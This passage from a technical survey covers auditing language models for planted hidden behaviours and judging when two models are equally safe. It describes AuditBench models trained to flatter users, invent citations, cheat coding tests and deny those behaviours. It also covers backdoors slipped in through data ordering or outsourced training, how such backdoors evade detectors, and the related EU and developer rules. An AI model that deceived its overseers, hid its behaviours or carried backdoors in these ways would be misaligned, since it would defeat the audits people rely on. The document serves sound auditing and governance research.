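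The main test suite here for hidden behavior in language models is *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favoring Russian interests. They planted each behavior in two ways, training the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way.

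Many of these models readily confessed to their planted behaviors when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models to imitate answers with the confessions removed (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and others with a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models.

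An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times with each model in each of the 13 tool settings.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0% when the target model continued plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it continued an answer the tool had started.

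Tools that read or altered hidden activity helped less. On models trained on documents and then with SFT, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and then with SFT, they made almost no difference, and on models trained with KTO they lowered success by three to four points. The hardest models were trained on conversations and with KTO, and no tool raised their success rate more than 2.1 points above that of chat.

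Sometimes the agent failed to act on useful evidence from a tool. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These success rates don't account for false alarms, because the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. None of the 13 settings uses CKA, curvature, volume estimates, weight noise or fine-tuning. The closest evidence for fine-tuning comes from Kane and colleagues. After excluding AuditBench models whose behavior was weak, they distinguished all seven of the models they tested from the original.

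*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a method that compares weights directly. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest component of each difference. It worked substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations.

### Why planted behavior may be a poor guide

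Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit. Narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training recipe matters. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven recipes and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every recipe. To measure the noise in their detection methods, they also looked for each quirk in models that had a different one.

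How easily the methods found a quirk still varied widely between recipes, and the easiest recipe for one quirk or method was often not the easiest for another. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the cake quirk, the only quirk tested this way, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the variation.

The more realistic recipes often made quirks harder to find. One recipe worked the quirk into data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. The researchers also trained new models on answers written by models that already had a quirk. They tested these new models and the models trained with the seven recipes using an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's hidden activity in words. The oracle led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for models trained with the recipes, but only 16.3% for models trained on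 the answers.

Planting a behavior can also damage the model, making the behavior harder to detect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that followed hidden decision rules. On average, the models kept only 85.7% of the original model's chat-quality score and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The researchers retrained them with a method that did less damage. The logit lens, which reads a hidden layer as if it were the last one, then improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

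AuditBench has been listed among the suites that reported only how often the planted behavior appears, but it also checks for unintended behavior and poorer instruction-following.

A method's detection rate on one set of planted behaviors does not estimate how many natural behaviors it would find. Natural behaviors supported by independent evidence make better tests, but Kane and colleagues had only two: Gemma's apparent distress and Qwen's false claims to have run code.

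### Looking in many places

If two 48-layer models had unrelated representations and each of their 2,304 pairs of layers had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 115 pairs would look significantly similar. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer, record the highest score among all the pairs, and repeat this many times. They then compare the real highest score with the shuffled ones. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because in their tests on random data, scores calibrated that way still rose with the number of layers.

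The same idea works with null networks. A tester can measure each network's average distance from the others at every layer, record the largest of these averages, and check whether the suspect's value is the highest of all. Nineteen null networks are still enough.

Correcting each comparison separately requires many more null networks. Suppose an auditor tests five behaviors at eight fractions of trained weights, which makes 40 comparisons. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 87%. The Holm correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by requiring the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/40, or 0.00125. A p-value based on ranking can be that small only with at least 799 null networks. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It suits a broad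 search in which the auditor will follow up each finding.

Repeated fine-tuning runs have a similar limit. With three seeds for each of two models, there are 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three. Even if all three of the suspect model's scores are higher than all three of the other model's, the p-value is 1 in 20. This only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold, so correcting for several comparisons would make the result non-significant unless the auditor first combines them into one number, such as the average gap across all fractions. The seeds also vary only the fine-tuning, so a significant result shows that the two models learn differently but not why.

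### The cost of comparing two models

The compute estimates in this section assume two models with 32 billion parameters and a data slice of 1,024 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. The unit for these estimates is a pass, which is one gradient calculation over the whole slice. Running a model on the slice without computing gradients takes about a third of a pass. Granziol and Juarev's timings for a Qwen model of this size imply that a pass takes about 75 seconds on eight chips, or 10 chip-minutes.

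**Output tests.** Generating 10,000 replies of 200 tokens from each model takes slightly more computation than one pass, though generating text is slower than processing existing text.

**Similarity scores.** Each model runs on the slice once, for a total of two-thirds of a pass, or about seven chip-minutes.

A noise sweep with ten noise levels and five random draws per level requires 100 runs over the slice for the two models. This is equivalent to 33 passes and takes between five and six chip-hours.

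**Curvature.** Each Hessian-vector product takes two passes, so a Lanczos estimate with s random starting directions (probes) and m steps takes 2sm passes per model. With one probe and ten steps, measuring both models takes 40 passes, or nearly seven chip-hours. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training quantized language models, used 200 probes and 100 steps. On this slice, those settings would take 80,000 passes for both models, or about 13,000 chip-hours.

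**Local learning coefficient.** *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight random walks of 4,000 steps, with 1,024 examples per step. This took about one chip-hour per training run for its small networks, but would take 64,000 passes here. One experiment in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used only two walks of 210 steps, with eight examples per step, to measure a whole model, which would take about seven passes here. But it averaged the loss over all the steps, including the early ones that researchers usually discard, so its estimates could be too low.

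**Controlled fine-tuning.** A limited-parameter comparison with eight fractions, three seeds and two models takes 48 runs, or 4,800 training steps at 100 steps per run. With eight examples per step, as in Kane and colleagues' AuditBench experiment, and no example longer than 1,024 tokens, this is at most 38 passes, or about six chip-hours. But their runs on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters took about one chip-hour each, so a more realistic total is about 48 chip-hours. Much of the extra time probably goes into generating answers. If the auditor tests 50 prompts every ten steps, the runs produce 24,000 answers, which another model has to grade.

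Calibration can take much more compute than the measurement. Adding 19 null networks to a similarity comparison raises the compute from two-thirds of a pass to seven passes, but pre-training one such network on a trillion tokens would take almost a million passes. For large models, testers will usually have to use null networks that share pre-training and differ only in their fine-tuning.

| Method | Access needed | What it ignores | Main false alarm | Main miss | Passes for two models |
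|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | outputs | weights and hidden activity | different software or chips | behavior with a rare trigger | about 1 |
| Similarity scores | hidden activity | overall scale, in the case of CKA | activity that doesn't affect the output | weak but important components | 0.7 |
| Curvature | weights and gradients | changes far from the current weights | different scale of weights | sensitivity in the particular direction of fine-tuning | 40 to 80,000 |
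| Local learning coefficient | weights and gradients | scale of weights | badly tuned random walk | regions that differ only in width | 7 to 64,000 |
| Noise and compression sweeps | weights and outputs | changes unlike the chosen disturbance | different scale of weights | behavior that the disturbance doesn't expose | about 33 |
| Controlled fine-tuning | right to train, and outputs | behaviors unlike the training data | a model that learns everything faster | behavior that nobody thought to test | about 38, plus grading |

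### Do the measurements agree?

There is little evidence on whether these methods agree. A few studies have applied two or more of them to the same models, but none described here has applied all six to models with nearly the same outputs.

The local learning coefficient agrees most closely with compressibility. Urdshals and colleagues found the two almost linearly related over large parts of training. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compared the coefficient with three measures based on curvature. The Hessian trace worked best of the three and showed similar stages of training. The Fisher matrix trace mostly agreed with it but was noisier. In Cullen and colleagues' grokking experiments, however, the Hessian trace rose at the end while the coefficient kept falling.

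*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) measures sharpness in two ways, as curvature at the trained weights and as curvature over a small distance around them, adjusting for the size of the weights. The two measures can differ substantially in how well they explain generalization.

Similar representations are better evidence of similar function than the reverse. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), networks with a representational similarity close to 1 almost always had high functional similarity, but so did many networks with low representational similarity.

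Some intervention results are consistent with this. Watts and colleagues trained a version of OLMo-2-1B for flatness, and it withstood both fine-tuning and rounding better than the ordinary version.

Xu and colleagues' study of reversible forgetting made the broadest comparison. Its measurements agreed on which models were recoverable and which were ruined, but the cases in between are less clear. One model's hidden activity had moved an average distance of 11.5 during unlearning, and relearning fully restored its accuracy on the removed text. Another model's activity had moved 11.8, but relearning raised its accuracy only from 37.8% to 46.9%.

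The first model relearned from the removed text itself and the second from text it was meant to keep, which may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues therefore say their measurements predict recovery only when the relearning procedure stays the same. The distances are also imprecise. Across four seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the first model's average distance ran from 1.7 to 21.4.

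## What evidence would be enough to treat two models as equivalent for safety?

Whether two models are equivalent depends on what people will do to them, just as Xu and colleagues' predictions of recovery depended on the relearning procedure. Networks A and B in the two-weight example are interchangeable as long as nobody changes their weights, but not after someone rounds those weights or trains the networks with plain gradient descent.

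Equivalence also depends on the safety claim. Two models may be equally unable to plan a cyberattack, while one is much more willing to deceive its users. The results of a hacking test on one model would then apply to the other, but the results of an honesty test would not.

A useful statement of equivalence specifies the safety claim, the inputs, the changes people may make to the models, and the largest acceptable difference. For example, a developer might claim that after up to 1,000 steps of training through its own fine-tuning service, a new model's rate of compliance with a stated set of harmful requests is at most one percentage point higher than the old model's.

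This claim is one-sided because it is acceptable for the new model to be safer, so the data only have to rule out that it is worse by the margin or more. But small differences can build up over a series of updates. If each of ten updates is allowed to be half a point worse than the model before it, the last can be five points worse than the model the developer originally tested. Comparing every update with the last fully tested model prevents this.

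### A fixed model behind an API

Many developers keep a model on their own computers and let customers send it prompts through an API. If the weights never change, a latent difference cannot affect the outputs, so output tests are the right kind of evidence. The tests should include attacks as well as ordinary prompts, with enough data to rule out a difference larger than the margin. Both models should also have the same instructions, tools, filters and time to reason, since any of these can change what a model does.

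The main danger is behavior triggered by something the tests don't include. A developer who tested one of Kane and colleagues' control models and treated the matching model organism as equivalent would have missed the organism's misbehavior, unless a prompt happened to mention the lack of review. Internal measurements can provide a hint that a difference exists, as they did for the fine-tuned copies of BERT.

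Outside testers also face the risk that a service may not be running the model that was tested, as Gao and colleagues' audit of commercial services suggests. But mistakes are easier to correct with a hosted model than with released weights, because the developer can monitor how customers use the model and withdraw it.

### A model that customers may fine-tune

When customers can fine-tune a model, testing the original models is no longer enough, because the permitted changes include every training run that the service accepts. For example, an evaluation of one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would have shown that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is safe, but the same fine-tuning would have been unsafe for a suppressed model with a similar score.

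Better evidence comes from fine-tuning both models in controlled tests, as far as the service allows. The data should include harmless examples, harmful ones and examples designed to get past the service's filters. The worst result matters more than the average, because a malicious customer needs only one dataset that works.

For ordinary customers, a random sample of training jobs can give a rough upper bound on the share that would make the new model unsafe. If a developer repeats 60 such jobs on that model and none makes it unsafe, the rule of three puts the share below about 5%. With 10,000 jobs, that could still mean about 500 unsafe models.

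The developer can instead test every fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. This avoids having to predict the effect of future training, but the testing does not catch a customer who trains in a backdoor and keeps the trigger secret.

### A model to be compressed for deployment

Compression is the easiest change to deal with because the developer knows in advance exactly what it will be. The developer can compress both models with the same method and software and then test the compressed versions, rather than predict the result from curvature or a similarity score.

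An evaluation that covers two models at full precision may not cover them after compression. Zhang and colleagues retrained one model without the Harry Potter books and made others unlearn them. At full precision, an evaluation of the retrained model would have applied to some of the unlearned models, but at 4 bits it would not have, because rounding brought back the unlearned text. Rounding to 8 bits did not bring it back, so a test of one compressed format does not cover the others.

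### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune, compress or edit them, or combine them with another model's. The developer can no longer filter requests or withdraw the model. No list of tests covers every possible change, so a claim of equivalence has to state how much effort it assumes an attacker will make. A developer might claim that neither model scores above 40% on questions about hazardous biology after a stated set of attacks, each with up to 10,000 training steps. Someone may later invent a better attack that the claim doesn't cover.

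Two of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested, one made with representation rerouting and the other with TAR, scored one point apart after prompt attacks but 30 points apart after tampering. A tester who used only prompts would have judged them equally safe.

Testers can strengthen the case by finding a reason to expect the ability to be missing, such as training data that never contained the relevant knowledge. They should also test both models with documents that an attacker could supply, because a model may be able to use hazardous information that it never learned.

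### The European rule for similar models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a formal rule for deciding when one model is about as safe as another. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, 2025, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rule is in the code's safety chapter (available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page), which applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters expected it to cover about five to 15 companies.

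The comparison is separate for each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model. For a given risk, a model can serve as a "safe reference model" under these conditions:

- It was on the market before the code's publication on July 10, 2025, or its provider has completed the code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
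- The provider has enough information about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The provider's own models automatically meet this condition.
- The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

Another model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under these conditions:

- The provider has looked for risks and does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
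- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for those specific to the risk, the model never scores higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

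The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement errors. If the reference model later no longer qualifies, the provider has six months to find another or complete the duties it had skipped.

A provider normally has to let independent outside experts evaluate the model before release. After release, it has to give such experts free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code lifts both requirements for any risk on which the model is similarly safe or safer. If the model meets that standard for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the updated report it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It still has to do its own evaluations and explain in its report to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

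None of the conditions requires the provider to compare weights, hidden activity or responses to further training. A hidden difference that nobody has looked for does not count as known, and the clause about other reasonable grounds does not oblige anyone to look. The closest thing to such a duty is the requirement that providers run the benchmarks under the code's general rules for evaluations. Those rules require strong efforts to bring out a model's capabilities and mention fine-tuning as one way to do so. A provider could take this to mean that it should fine-tune both models before comparing their scores, but the definition does not say so explicitly.

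The benchmark condition can favor a model whose knowledge is only suppressed over one that never had it. The model with representation rerouting that Che and colleagues tested would score below a hypothetical reference model that never learned the material and gets 30%, even though tampering could restore most of the rerouted model's knowledge. The provider would know that it had used rerouting, so the condition about known differences might still rule the model out, depending on whether the provider expected anyone to be able to tamper with it.

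### What the benchmarks leave out

Equal benchmark scores are informative about safety only if the benchmarks cover the relevant risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned the tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replicating or developing AI autonomously. Two models could therefore give the same answer to every question and still differ completely in these capabilities.

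This criticism applies more to general benchmarks than to the code, which also requires benchmarks specific to each risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several such benchmarks for loss of control, including one for autonomous replication. But the code's benchmark condition mentions only capabilities, so a difference in tendencies, such as a greater willingness to deceive, matters under the code only if the provider already knows about it or finds it in other evaluations.

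The phrase "negligible margin of error" is better read as requiring the margin itself to be negligible. If any gap within the margin were acceptable, a smaller benchmark would make the condition easier to meet, because its margin is wider. On a benchmark of 200 questions that two models each answer about half right, the 95% margin of error for the difference between their scores is about ten percentage points, or somewhat less if they tend to miss the same questions. Reducing it to one point would take about 20,000 questions.

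### When developers test a changed model again

METR's template closely follows the European conditions but adds differences in architecture and deployment to what a provider should consider. Including deployment is useful because it covers changes in what people may do with a model. For models that qualify, the template allows lighter evaluations, less outside testing and simpler reports, while the developer continues to watch for unexpected behavior.

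When METR revised the template in November 2025, it stated that the document does not represent its recommendations in the absence of legal requirements. The revised template calls for quick tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each stage of later training, and before the model gets new tools. It also quotes Commission guidelines that legally treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Legal identity is therefore a poor guide to equivalence, because an ordinary model and a password-locked version of it could count as one model, although the guidelines also require the provider to keep assessing that model.

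By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ in detail, but under all three, an increase in capability is the main reason for an extra assessment of publicly available models.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new model's first release. A later version needs another if meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google decides by looking at the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed.

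Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has publicly analyzed. Anthropic also publishes a report every three to six months that covers all its public models. The report may group similar models if the company justifies doing so, but the policy does not define "similar".

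OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) comes closest to the idea that equivalence depends on what changes to a model are permitted. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model, or releasing its weights, can mean the earlier assessment no longer applies, even though the model is the same. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers may fine-tune the model to estimate what an attacker could get it to do.

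According to a footnote in the same framework, however, if a model is below OpenAI's "High" capability level, versions that the company fine-tunes, quantizes or distills from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Distilling a model means training another model to imitate it. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

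The presumption is reasonable if the original tests measured the most that the model could do. OpenAI tries to ensure this by testing a version that almost never refuses. The presumption fails when the model scored low because its knowledge was suppressed, as with the unlearned models that recovered their knowledge after 4-bit rounding. It also applies poorly to tendencies, because fine-tuning can make a model more willing to cause harm without making it more capable.

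In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, and said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the European standard, so a model that is similarly safe or safer does not need the six-monthly report update. The code also lets a provider skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exemption is broader, because it requires only that capabilities have not changed "materially". However, OpenAI separately promises an update if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

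### Evidence from how a model was made

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls training can plant differences in some networks that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. Accidental differences are not necessarily as hard to find. But if someone had the motive and skill to hide a difference, even perfect results on every test would leave room for doubt, and the remaining evidence would have to come from the model's history.

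The simplest evidence is that the two models have identical weights. Anyone with both files can check this by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if even one digit of a file changes. If the hashes match, the networks will respond alike to any later training or compression, apart from randomness and rounding. No other evidence covers so many changes with so little work. A match does not cover differences in how people can use the models, so the same weights can be acceptably safe behind an API and too dangerous to release.

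Training records are useful when the weights differ. They list the starting weights, the data and their order, the software, the settings and the random seeds. If a new model is a tested model plus 100 training steps on customer-service conversations, we can use the record to narrow down what the new model could have learned. Research on unlearning already relies on this kind of evidence when it uses a model retrained without the removed data as a reference. We believe the reference lacks that data because the researchers know what they trained it on, and no measurement of the finished model could establish this as well.

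Training records can be incomplete or false, and small omissions matter. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that an attacker can create a backdoor just by changing the order of the training data. Even a perfect record doesn't show what the network learned. For example, the copies of BERT that scored so differently on trick questions had the same starting weights and fine-tuning data.

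### Repeating the training

Jia and colleagues studied how a client can check a record of training done by somebody else. The client rents computers from several cloud companies and suspects that some of the companies may insert backdoors. Testing the finished model is a weak defense, because a dishonest company could evade a standard backdoor detector by using a lower learning rate for the backdoored data.

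Their method divides the training into short runs. One company does all of them, and the client also sends a random selection to the other companies, with the same starting weights, data and settings. The client then measures the distance between each pair of models the companies return. Honest companies should return similar models, so a model that is unusually far from the rest suggests tampering. When half of the companies each inserted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the dishonest ones. It also worked with as few as three companies.

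Honest training runs don't match exactly because hardware noise and random choices cause small differences. Jia and colleagues keep the runs short so that these differences have little time to grow. If training were perfectly repeatable, the client could detect any tampering by comparing the files, even a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model could find. With noise, the client still has to judge whether a distance is larger than normal.

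The method also requires that some of the companies be honest and that the dishonest ones neither cooperate nor use the same backdoor. The client also has to check enough of the training. Suppose it repeats a random 5% of the runs, sending each to two extra companies, which adds 10% to the cost. The client then has about a 95% chance of repeating at least one tampered run if the main company tampers with 60, but only a 5% chance if it tampers with one.

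Adding 10% to the cost of pre-training a large model could mean millions of dollars, and few developers would want to share their data and weights with several other companies. Repeating a short fine-tuning run is much more practical. Cryptographic proofs that a company followed the agreed procedure would make repetition unnecessary, but Jia and colleagues think they require far too much computation at present.

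Successfully repeating the training shows that the developer followed the recipe, but not that the recipe is safe, because a harmful example in the agreed training data would affect every copy.

### Should safety rules require latent measurements?

These measurements are arguably too immature for safety rules. A required test needs known error rates, and nobody has measured how often similarity scores, curvature or volume estimates give the wrong answer for large models with nearly the same outputs. Without those rates, a regulator could not justify any particular threshold. Some thresholds would also be easy to cheat, since a company could often lower the Hessian trace just by rescaling its model's layers. A model that passed such a test might receive less scrutiny than if there were no test.

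The opposing argument is that output tests alone have already failed. Zhang and colleagues, Che and colleagues, and O'Brien and colleagues all found models that scored about the same on the usual tests but behaved differently after a change that real users make. A company that claims equivalence is usually asking to skip some testing, so it should have to show that the claim is true. The lack of a perfect measurement is then a reason to do the full evaluation rather than assume the models are alike.

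These arguments are mostly about different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first is convincing for scores computed from an unchanged network, such as CKA or the local learning coefficient. It is much weaker when applied to compressing or fine-tuning both models and then repeating the output tests. Those tests give results in familiar terms, such as the share of hazardous questions a model answers correctly. A company also has less opportunity to cheat by rescaling the weights if the testers try several learning rates.

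A modest change to the European rule would apply the benchmark condition twice, once to the models as they are and once after the changes the provider plans to allow. Methods that are still being validated, such as limited-parameter fine-tuning, could remain optional, but a worrying result would give the provider reasonable grounds to doubt that the models are similar. The extra testing time is not a strong objection, because the fine-tuning comparison estimated in the previous section takes about 48 chip-hours, and the code considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.
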